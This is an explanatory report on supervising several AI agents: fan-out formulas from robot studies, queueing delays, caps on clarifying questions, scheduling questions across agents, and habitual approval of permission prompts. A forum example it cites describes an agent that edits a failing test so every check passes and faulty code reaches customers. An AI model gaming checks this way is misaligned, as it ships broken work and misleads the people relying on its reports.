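Training may work better than instructions. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague requests and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Huang and colleagues found that the share of tasks on which agents asked for clarification varied about twice as much between harnesses, the software around the model, as between models. A company that wants better questions may therefore gain more from changing its harness than from changing its model.

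Even an agent with perfect estimates can ask a question the manager can't answer. If $r$ is the chance that the reply resolves the question, and an unhelpful reply has no effect, the answer is worth $reL$ and the threshold becomes $c/(rL)$. With a 50% chance of a useful reply, the threshold for the 60-minute mistake doubles from 8% to 17%. An answer that comes too late to change the work also lowers $r$. A manager who feels obliged to reply may make something up, and an agent that treats this as a firm instruction will stop looking for the right answer.

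## How many agents can one person supervise?

A manager who runs one agent only has to decide whether each question is worth the interruption. With six agents, some questions also have to wait, because the manager can answer only one at a time. Robotics researchers faced this problem about twenty years before coding agents became common, when they wanted one operator to direct several robots. They found a simple formula for the number of robots a person can handle, then ran experiments that showed its weaknesses.

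### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can ignore it. A robot left alone eventually reaches the end of its instructions, runs into an obstacle or wanders into a dead end. Its neglect time is how long it works before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again.

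Let $N$ be the neglect time and $I$ the interaction time. Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts $I + N$ and takes up $I$ of the user's time, so it uses a fraction $I/(I+N)$ of the user's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots that together use up all of that attention, is the inverse of the fraction:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{I+N}{I} = \frac{N}{I} + 1.$$

Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is the time an agent works alone divided by the time the person then spends on it, plus one for the agent the person is dealing with. If an agent works on a sales report for 20 minutes before it needs the manager, and the manager then spends five minutes on it, fan-out is five, because four agents can work while the manager deals with the fifth.

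A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take the user so long that the gain would disappear.

Interaction involves choosing which robot to help, working out what situation it is in, planning what it should do and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

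### What happened when people ran several robots

A year later, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in races where eight people competed for prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and had to find ten targets in a maze. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. They used three kinds of robot with the same controls, and two densities of obstacles.

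| What the robot did at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounced off and kept going | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planned a way around it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People could therefore direct from one or two robots to nine, depending on how well the robots coped alone and how hard the maze was. Fan-out for the planning robots also fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution, which made people scroll around the maze.

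Fan-out also fell when the robots were faster. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots lowered it from 2.5 to 0.9, because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. At 0.9, people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

Faster AI models also shorten an agent's turns, but this needn't reduce the work done. A manager who spends five minutes on each turn can handle 12 turns an hour. If each turn takes an agent 45 minutes, the manager can keep ten agents in use, counting the one the manager is dealing with. If a faster model does the same work in half the time, the manager can keep only 5.5 agents in use but still handles 12 turns an hour, so just as much gets done. Fan-out is therefore a poor target in itself, because a company whose employees each run many agents may simply have slow ones.

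Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, looked for the team size that gave the best results. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes. Each participant scored a point for every object and lost one for every robot still inside when time ran out. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map. This task stood in for the judgement a real operator might have to supply.

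The number of objects people collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then levelled off. People with six or eight robots also left more robots in the maze than people with two or four. The best results came with four to six robots.

The formula predicted this range only when Crandall and Cummings measured neglect and interaction times in sessions with six or eight robots. With two robots, it gave a lower figure, because people with little else to do kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time. With larger teams, people left a robot alone until it reached its goal. A manager who closely supervises a single agent could likewise underestimate how many agents they could run. But participants with more robots also became worse at choosing which one to help, so longer neglect times didn't always mean better delegation.

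### Robots that wait and problems nobody notices

The original formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem, which the researchers call a loss of situation awareness. If $W$ is the total of these waits, the corrected formula is

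$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N}{I+W} + 1.$$

In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. The most basic version showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with the others. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

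One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. In the harder sessions, it led to long queues because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. A tool that helps a manager organise twenty agents could have the same effect. However, the comparison between versions is weak because only three people used each one.

The corrected formula may also underestimate how many drones one person can supervise. It counts a drone's wait as time the operator spends on that drone, although an operator who hasn't noticed a problem could be helping another drone. When Crandall and Cummings applied the correction to their maze data, its predictions varied less with team size but fell below the four to six robots that had worked best. None of the four methods they tried predicted that range consistently.

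Results for drones vary as widely as those for simulated robots in mazes. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review studies in which one person could control at most 12 missiles that flew themselves, five combat drones, or two drones when that person had to handle both navigation and sensors. They doubt that these numbers are directly comparable, because the studies differ in what counts as control and how much of the work was automated.

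### The formula applied to AI agents

Turn length is the closest available measure of an AI agent's neglect time. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. If the user then takes two minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, fan-out is $0.75/2 + 1$, or about 1.4, so the user can't keep even two agents busy. A 45-minute turn with five minutes of handling gives $45/5 + 1$, or 10. Turns that long are rare, and both handling times are assumptions, but the calculation shows how one person can struggle to supervise two agents while another can supervise ten.

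An agent's neglect time can be shorter than its turn. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong time zone ten minutes into a 45-minute turn, and all its later work depends on that choice. The agent keeps running, but its useful neglect time is ten minutes, which reduces fan-out from ten to three. Olsen and Wood had a similar problem when they first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until the robots stopped. Their figures were too high because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. Fan-out calculated from turn lengths is therefore likely to be too high on underspecified tasks.

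Notifying the manager when an agent stops should remove many of the unnoticed waits that Cummings and Mitchell observed, but it doesn't help when an agent has misunderstood the task and is still working. People also miss notifications. If ten minutes usually pass before the manager notices that an agent has stopped, the corrected formula gives $45/(5+10) + 1$, or four agents instead of ten. That estimate is cautious, since the manager may spend those ten minutes on something useful.

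Handling time also grows with the number of agents. Suppose that each additional agent adds 30 seconds to every interaction, because the manager has more to keep track of. With $n$ agents, each interaction then takes $5 + 0.5(n-1)$ minutes, and the manager's attention runs out when

$$n = \frac{45}{5+0.5(n-1)} + 1,$$

which gives about 6.7 agents. A small cost for switching between agents therefore removes a third of the capacity.

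### Why an average fan-out misleads

Even if all the averages are right, ten agents won't stop at even intervals. Three may stop within the same minute, and then none for half an hour. The manager can't save that free half hour for the next time three stop together.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how quickly delays grow. If a request takes $S$ minutes on average and the manager is busy a fraction $\rho$ of the time, a request waits on average

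$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times S$$

minutes before the manager starts on it. With five-minute requests, the wait is 5 minutes when the manager is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. A plan that keeps the manager almost fully occupied looks efficient, but most of the agents' requests then spend far longer in the queue than the manager spends on them.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few long, and that the manager handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. If every request took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long. If agents tended to stop together, for instance because the manager started them all at nine o'clock, the waits would be longer.

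The formula also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue gets. That may be true of a help desk with thousands of customers, but an agent that has stopped for an answer doesn't send new requests, so a manager with ten agents can never have more than ten requests waiting. The table shows what happens with a fixed number of agents when turns average 45 minutes, handling a request averages five, and both vary randomly.

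| Agents | Share of time the manager is busy | Average wait per request | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 3 minutes | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 6 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 10 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 27 minutes | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50 minutes | 9.0 |

With ten agents, the wait is ten minutes, whereas the first formula would give 25 minutes for an equally busy manager. On average, only 7.5 of the ten agents are working, instead of the nine that the fan-out formula predicts. Adding ten more agents raises that average by just 1.5 and lengthens the wait to 50 minutes. Each added agent contributes less, but there is no sharp limit at ten.

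Keeping the manager busy all the time may also make the answers worse. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, the manager reaches that level with eight agents, even though the formula gives a fan-out of ten. The operators in those studies were controlling vehicles, so 70% is only a rough guide for office work. But a manager with meetings and other duties has much less than 70% of the day for agents anyway.

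The order in which the manager answers agents also affects how long they wait. Suppose three agents stop at the same time, one needing a 20-minute review, one a one-minute answer and one a four-minute approval. If the manager takes them in that order, the agents wait 0, 20 and 21 minutes, an average of almost 14. If the manager goes from shortest to longest, the average wait is two minutes, and the manager still spends 25 minutes in total.

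Software could sort the requests, but a bad measure of urgency can make matters worse. Olsen and Goodrich describe a system that directs the user to whichever robot is making the least progress. A robot with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list, although the user would do best to abandon it. An agent stuck on an impossible task could take up a manager's attention in the same way.

### Reports from people who run several agents

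Researchers have tested people controlling two, four, six or eight robots, but no one has run a comparable experiment with AI agents. The evidence on agents is mostly anecdotes from software engineers. Willison and Osmani both put the limit at about four demanding threads of work at once, but each is one experienced developer judging from their own practice.

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report a similar number at OpenAI in *Une spécification open source pour l’orchestration de Codex*, where they write that most people could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at a time. With more, productivity dropped. Engineers forgot which session was doing what and switched between windows to put agents back on track. This evidence covers more people but is still anecdotal, because the post doesn't explain how anyone measured comfort or productivity.

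These estimates of about four also match some of the robot studies, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. A person directing robots in an eight-minute race and an engineer reviewing code use their attention very differently. In the robot studies, the number changed with the task, and it probably does for agents too.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues responded to the limit by changing how people at OpenAI give work to agents. Their system, Symphony, watches a project's task board, starts an agent for every open task that doesn't depend on unfinished work, and restarts agents that crash or get stuck. Engineers write the tasks and review the results, but they no longer follow each session. On some teams, the number of accepted code changes rose to six times its previous level within three weeks.

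That figure comes from the company that sells Codex, covers only some teams and counts changes regardless of their value. Engineers had also begun starting speculative tasks and discarding results they didn't like, because trying an idea had become so easy. Accepted changes exclude that discarded work, but some of the increase could still come from changes nobody would have bothered to make before.

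*Building Symphony*, by the engineer who built the system, describes a project to replace a software framework. An agent analysed the code and wrote a plan, and after a review the system divided the work into more than 20 tasks. One person can oversee dozens of pieces of work this way, through a coordinating agent. Fewer than 20 agents would have run at once, though, because some tasks had to wait for others.

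A less successful trial shows that the approach depends on having the usual tests and instructions for agents. The engineer set up a simple to-do app without them and told one agent to keep inventing features for others to build. The agents broke one another's work and got stuck on conflicting changes. The coordinating software ran without trouble, so starting many agents was easier than getting them to work together.

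### Why one person reports four and another reports dozens

The limit of about four applies to demanding threads. People who run dozens of agents usually give them work that needs less of their attention. Kotliarskyi and colleagues leave most routine work to Symphony, but still use ordinary interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgement. When the goal is exact and software can check the result, as with the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, each agent needs hardly any of the person's time, so one person can supervise an almost unlimited number.

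Managers also review at different depths. For the same 45-minute turns, a manager who skims each result for two minutes has a fan-out of 23.5, and one who studies it for 15 minutes has a fan-out of four. A reported limit is therefore not much use without the review time. In one drone study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, operators grew used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals and attacked more things that weren't targets.

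Missing information still takes up somebody's time when agents don't ask about it. In Symphony, the engineer can't easily correct an agent halfway through. *Building Symphony* says that if a task description turns out to be too vague, the engineer rewrites it and has the agent start again from scratch. The engineer then spends time reviewing and rejecting a bad result instead of answering a question.

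Rejecting bad results can take more of a person's time than answering questions. Suppose a manager needs five minutes to review a report, and half of the reports are useless because the instructions left something out. The manager then spends ten minutes per usable report and gets six an hour. If spending two minutes answering a question before each report would prevent all of these failures, each usable report would take seven minutes, and the manager would get between eight and nine an hour. Letting the agents guess would save the manager time only if fewer than about 29% of the reports would be useless.

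A coordinating agent can reduce the number of questions that reach the manager. If twenty agents all need to know the time zone, it can ask the manager once and pass the answer on. It can also look up answers in the company's records. But if it guesses wrong about something only the manager knows, all twenty agents will make the same mistake.

Managers of people face a similar limit, called the span of control, and they too can supervise more staff when the work is routine. The most direct way to find a person's limit is the method Olsen and Goodrich describe for robots, which is to add more until the results stop improving. A manager could run two agents one week, four the next and six after that, and count the reports that pass a careful check each week. The check matters because extra agents, like the extra robots in the maze, can increase both finished results and losses.

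## How should a limited number of questions be spent?

A manager with six agents can't answer every question they might ask, so someone has to decide how many questions each agent may ask, and which ones. An interruption budget caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask during a task. In current products, the budget depends mostly on how the user starts the agent, and it is zero for agents that run unattended.

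### When nobody can answer

A shop may schedule its sales report for 5 a.m., when nobody is awake to answer a question about time zones. For runs like this, Anthropic offers a Claude Code setting that removes the tool agents use to ask questions. The setting also blocks any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, and tells the agent not to try it again. The run then continues, and its final output lists the blocked actions. Scheduled Codex runs work similarly. An action fails if it needs more access than the user's settings allow, according to OpenAI's *Automations*.

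A blocked action leaves a record, but the agent may leave none when it guesses instead of asking a question. The manager can see in the morning that the agent tried to open the customer records and couldn't. If the agent had to guess the time zone, the manager will find out only if the agent wrote the guess down.

A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, describes what can go wrong when an agent guesses. A user tells the agent to get a program's tests to pass. One test expects an order to total $42, but the code now produces $46.20. Either the code is wrong or the test is out of date, and only the user knows which. The agent wrongly guesses that the test is out of date and changes it, so every check passes and the faulty code goes out to customers.

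For unattended runs, the developer Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, suggests telling the agent to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision with a comment. For the sales report, the comment would help more than the rule, because it's hard to say which time zone is the conservative choice. The agent can also stop, as in Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*, where a question that can't reach the user produces an error "instead of silently proceeding". A company might prefer an error when an agent is about to pay a supplier, but a marked guess when it is preparing an internal report.

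An agent that can't ask questions during a run can still ask one at the end. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* explains how to resume a finished run with a new instruction. The sales agent could do everything that doesn't depend on the time zone, finish by asking about it, and complete the report once the manager replies. The manager gets the report later but isn't interrupted.

### When somebody is there

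Interactive sessions allow more questions. Claude Code's question tool lets the agent ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and Anthropic notes that the agent pauses until the user replies. Subagents can't use the tool, so their questions have to reach the user through the main agent.

Several products have a planning mode in which the agent asks about requirements before changing any code. GitHub (2026) added one to its Copilot agent in January, and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announced another. Planning modes encourage questions at the start, when answers tend to help most.

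Default settings may discourage agents from asking questions once work begins. Claude Code's interactive sessions now normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic says this mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request or a saved skill relies on them.

OpenAI has been testing a way for its agent to ask questions without stopping work. In an early version of Codex from September 2026, the agent carries on with other work while a question stays open, and the user can answer it later or skip it. Vaughan (2026) adds that the agent can send several questions together, with suggested answers.

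Customer-service conversations leave room for only a few questions. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, agents with no cap on questions asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per session, plus 3.4 requests that the company's rules required, such as asking customers to prove their identity.

### The attention cost of a question

Counting questions treats a necessary question and a pointless one as equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure attention cost, which is higher for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. If $Q$ is the set of optional questions in a session, the session's attention cost is

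$$A = \sum_{q \in Q} \left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{r(q)}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}\right)\right].$$

The 1 is a fixed penalty for interrupting the person at all. The readability score $r(q)$ runs from 0 to 20 and is high for questions that are easy to understand and answer. The value score $v(q)$ runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. An AI model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply.

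Each question therefore uses between 1 and 3 units. Suppose the sales agent asks which time zone to use, and the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value. That question uses $1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$ units. If the agent asks just as clearly which database holds the orders, when it could have looked this up, the question might score 1 for value and use 2 units.

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to check the measure against human opinion. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of their judgments, excluding ties. The value score alone agreed with them almost as often, but readability alone did little better than chance. Needless questions may therefore tire people more than badly worded ones, though readability differed little within the pairs, so the test might have missed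 its effect. The annotators also only read the conversations, without answering the questions themselves.

### What agents lose under a cap

Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three questions on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom support and in online shopping. Eight models attempted each task three times. GPT-5.5 played the customer, who opened with a general request and gave details only when asked. Once an agent had used up its questions, the system blocked further ones and told it to continue with the information it had. Requests that the company's rules required didn't count toward the cap.

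The table gives the averages. Reward is the benchmark's score for the task, from 0 to 100.

| Cap | Questions asked | Attention cost saved | Reward | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.84 | – | 49.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| No questions | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |

Agents with a cap on questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned without one. These percentages overstate the benefit of capped asking, because agents that asked nothing already earned 72% of the uncapped reward. Asking without a cap raised reward by 14 points, and agents limited to one question lost about half of that gain.

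Each message counted once against the cap, even if it contained several questions. With a cap of one, the number of separate questions still fell by 68%, almost as much as the number of messages, so bundling doesn't explain the savings. The required requests, such as identity checks, matter more. If each of them also counts as one unit, caps of one, two and three reduce the total by 38%, 27% and 17%. A company that wants to spare its customers' attention might therefore do better to shorten its identity checks.

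Telling agents to ask questions sparingly worked less well than capping the number of questions. The instruction reduced the human attention they used by 16%, but it also lowered reward by 2.4 points, so they gained no more from each unit of attention than before.

### Who is better off with a cap?

A cap on questions is worthwhile if the user values the saved attention more than the lost reward. A cap of three is worthwhile for a user who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

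Agents without a cap asked 0.94 more questions per session than agents with a cap of three and earned 2.8 more points, or about three points per extra question. Suppose each point raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and a failed task wastes 60 minutes of the user's time. Each extra question then saves the user a little under two minutes on average. Questions asked under a cap of one save about five minutes each, because they raised the reward by about eight points per question. If a failure would waste ten hours instead, even the extra questions save about 18 minutes each. A cap of three therefore suits a busy person with a routine task, but not a task where failure would waste many hours.

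The right cap also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.5 points without asking questions, 74.3 with a cap of three and 74.4 with no cap, so a cap of three barely lowered its score. On telecom tasks, it gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained only 5.5 points from 5.7 questions. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

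The effect of a cap also depends on the task. On the shopping tasks, a single question preserved 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20% to 35% in the other three areas, partly because a shopper can state several preferences in one reply. A cap of three increased the attention required from users there by 10%. Agents without a cap had asked only 1.28 questions on average, and telling them they could ask three seems to have encouraged them to ask more.

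Even without a cap, agents learned only 31% of what the shoppers wanted. Failing to ask questions was a bigger problem there than asking unnecessary ones, and no cap can fix that. Caps also did little for research tasks, where the user held many separate clues and typically gave one per question. With caps of one to eight questions, agents used an average of 16% less of the user's attention on these tasks, but their reward fell by 3.1 points.

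### Checking a question against earlier answers

The system around an agent can limit how many questions it asks, and can also check each one before it reaches the user. Zhang and colleagues tested a method they call memory-guided review, in which a second call to the same model compares the question with everything the user has already said, a summary of the task so far and relevant tool results. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the agent already has the answer or could look it up.

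Under the same caps, this review reduced the demand on people's attention by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with value scores of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with scores of 8 or more. It added about eight seconds of computing per session, which is worthwhile if it spares a person even one needless question.

Without the memory, review made agents earn less reward for the same amount of human attention, and the reviewer removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In one telecom test, agents often asked for a phone number that the customer had already given, because that part of the conversation was no longer in view. Letting the reviewer see more of the recent conversation roughly halved these repeated questions, and a lasting record of the customer's replies almost eliminated them.

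The reviewer sometimes mistook the available options for the user's preferences. On the shopping tasks, 95% of the questions it blocked were about preferences the agent was supposed to find out. A product page might list every waist size, for example, but not the one the shopper needs. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, reward on these tasks rose by 5.2 points for three models. In preliminary tests on retail support, however, the same rule seemed to lower reward. A reviewer for the sales report could make a similar mistake if it found two time zones in the accounting software and decided that the agent didn't need to ask the manager which one to use.

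These results depend on how freely the simulated customers gave information. When customers revealed only what the agent asked for, review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points with a cap of one. Under the original instructions of the customer-service tests, review lowered the reward by 2.5 points. Caps saved attention in both cases, so the evidence for caps is stronger than the evidence for review.

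### Several agents: search, ask or carry on

A separate cap for each agent doesn't protect a person who runs many of them from too many questions. Six agents with three questions each can ask 18 in total, and the cap doesn't affect which question the person sees first. Wang and colleagues study this problem with a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention.

In the model, each agent has one task with one missing detail. It also has a known amount of other work that doesn't depend on the detail. The task is complete when the agent has done that work and either the agent or the person has supplied the detail. Time passes in equal periods, which go as follows:

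1. A central program decides whether to send the person a new question.
2. The person is available with probability $a$, and if available can answer one waiting question.
3. Each agent searches the records once, does one unit of its other work, or waits.
4. If a search finds the detail, the agent withdraws any question it has sent about it.

The program tries to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_i \left(w_i C_i + c_i S_i + \kappa_i Q_i + \eta H_i\right).$$

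$C_i$ is the number of periods until task $i$ is complete, and $w_i$ is the penalty for each period of delay, which is higher for urgent tasks. $S_i$ is the number of searches for the task, each with a penalty of $c_i$. $Q_i$ is 1 if the program sends a question about the task, which has a penalty of $\kappa_i$ because the notification disturbs the person. $H_i$ is 1 if the person answers, which has a penalty of $\eta$.

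A failed search makes the next one less promising. With $p$ again standing for the initial chance that the detail is on record, and $\alpha$ for the chance that one search finds it if it is, the next search after $k$ failures succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this chance is 30% for the first search, then 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

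Suppose the agent has finished its other work and sent a question, but the person is away. Another search is worth its cost if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, which is the cost of the person's answer plus the cost of an expected wait of $1/a$ periods. If an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time, this term equals 3. The agent should then keep searching while the chance of success is above 3.3%, so it should stop after five failures.

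When the agent should first send the question depends on the cost of a notification. In this example, it should ask immediately if the cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the cost is 3, and after three failed searches if the cost is 8.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to interrupt the manager when it has plenty left to do. In one of their examples, a single search settles whether the detail is on record, and the chance that it is there is 50%. A search costs 0.1, a notification, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the manager is available half the time. The expected total costs are as follows.

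| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If an agent has nothing else to do while it waits for an answer, searching first takes up no useful time and may save the person a question. If it still has other work, a search delays that work, but the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. A sales agent that still has to lay out the charts should therefore ask about the time zone and start on the charts. If the charts are finished, it should check last quarter's report for the time zone before asking.

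The difference in cost is small here, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has a unit of other work. In a wider set of cases with repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers at least 88% of the time.

Agents can also ask more when they are able to withdraw a question. If an agent with one unit of work had to stop searching once it asked, it would search first, with a loss of 3.60. When it can keep searching and withdraw the question, it does better to ask first, which lowers the loss to 3.55. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would wrongly prefer to make them stop searching once they ask.

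### Why no agent-by-agent ranking is optimal

When several questions are waiting, the obvious approach is to score each one by its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone, then answer the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right if it depends only on the question's own task. Their counterexample uses three tasks, which could be these from the shop:

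| Question | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How should the checkout combine discounts? | 4 | 75% |
| Which time zone should the report use? | 1 | 10% |
| How should the report on returns treat refunds? | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available but can answer only one question per period, and the agents have no other work. If only the checkout and time-zone questions are waiting, the checkout question should go first, because the expected cost is 6.10 in that order and 6.14 in the reverse order.

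Once the refund question is also waiting, starting with the checkout question costs 7.65 and starting with the time-zone question costs 7.36, so the time-zone question should now go first instead of the checkout question. If the manager answers the checkout question first, the other two will probably still be waiting afterwards. If the manager answers the time-zone question while the checkout agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only the refund question remains. A score based only on each task's own features would rank the checkout and time-zone questions the same way in both cases, because neither task has changed.

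### Pricing the delay to other agents

Finding the exact best plan takes too much computing when there are many tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues instead build an approximation from small problems that a computer can solve exactly. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it had a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they share one. The extra cost of sharing is

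$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

Suppose two agents have finished their other work and can get their missing details only from the manager, who is available half the time. Each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1. The manager should answer the more urgent question first, so the other agent waits two extra periods on average, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is 2.

The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up every $V_i$ and every $\Delta_{ij}$. In each period, it chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when no more than two details are missing. When searching can no longer find any missing details, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

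In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Agents can achieve most of that saving without coordinating. A simpler policy, in which each agent weighs searching against asking as if it had the person to itself, was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, although its worst case was 21% above. Coordination matters more when more agents compete for the same person. In a separate set of simulations, the full policy did 2.3% better than the simpler one with four tasks and 12.1% better with 48. This was partly because it had agents search more, and an agent that finds its own answer leaves the person free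 for the others. A manager with four agents could therefore get most of the benefit if each agent decides sensibly when to ask.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. The full policy saved 11.2% compared with the simpler one when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, but at most 2.5% in the other three conditions. Each condition included only ten groups and the results varied widely, though the 11.2% saving is close to the 9.4% that the mathematical model predicted. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. The agents also never misjudged whether a document settled the missing detail, which is unlikely with a real company's records.

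### When the probabilities are wrong

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the program has accurate values for how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested the policy with wrong estimates of these probabilities on 144 cases with four tasks. Its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but single cases could be 10% above the optimum. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the simpler policy did better.

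Other assumptions in the model may matter more in an office. Its agents never guess, so the model leaves out drafts and stated assumptions, which often take less of the manager's attention than a question does. The person in the model is available at random and answers one question at a time, whereas a real manager might answer eight in a row after lunch, and agents could hold their less urgent questions until then. The model also treats each missing detail as separate. If three agents need the same time zone, one answer helps all of them, so that question deserves a higher priority than the model would give it.

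A cap doesn't need any of these estimates, which helps when agents judge their own questions badly. Zhang and colleagues gave three GPT models both a cap and their adaptation of Dong's value-of-information method, which had saved no attention on its own. Under the same caps, agents with the method asked almost as many questions as agents without it, but their questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and they earned 4.6 fewer points of reward for the same amount of attention.

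As a practical compromise, a manager with several agents could set a single cap on questions for the whole group and use a program to merge duplicates and give priority to the tasks that a delay would hurt most. Neither study tested this. The cap would need an exception for serious mistakes, because an agent about to delete order records should be able to ask even if the others have used up the day's questions.

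## What happens when there is more to check and approve than people can read?

Limiting how many questions an agent asks still leaves the manager with two other jobs. The agent that builds the sales report may need permission to open the customer records, and somebody has to check the finished report. Both can take more time than the manager has, but companies have found it much easier to let software handle the permissions than the checking.

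To approve an action before the agent takes it, the manager has to judge whether it is safe and within what they asked for. In a review, the manager judges the result against what they wanted. An agent can get permission for every command and still count refunds on the wrong day, because opening the order database is equally safe whichever day the manager wanted.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the system that has since replaced most of those prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people approve out of habit, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of requests for single actions.

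Users can approve nearly everything and still be reading carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them. People may reject plans more often than single commands because a plan gives them more to object to. But careful reading is hard to keep up when dangerous commands are this rare. At 20 seconds per command, a user would read for about five and a half hours for each dangerous command they found. That is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed 50 hours of work, but not if it would have destroyed only two.

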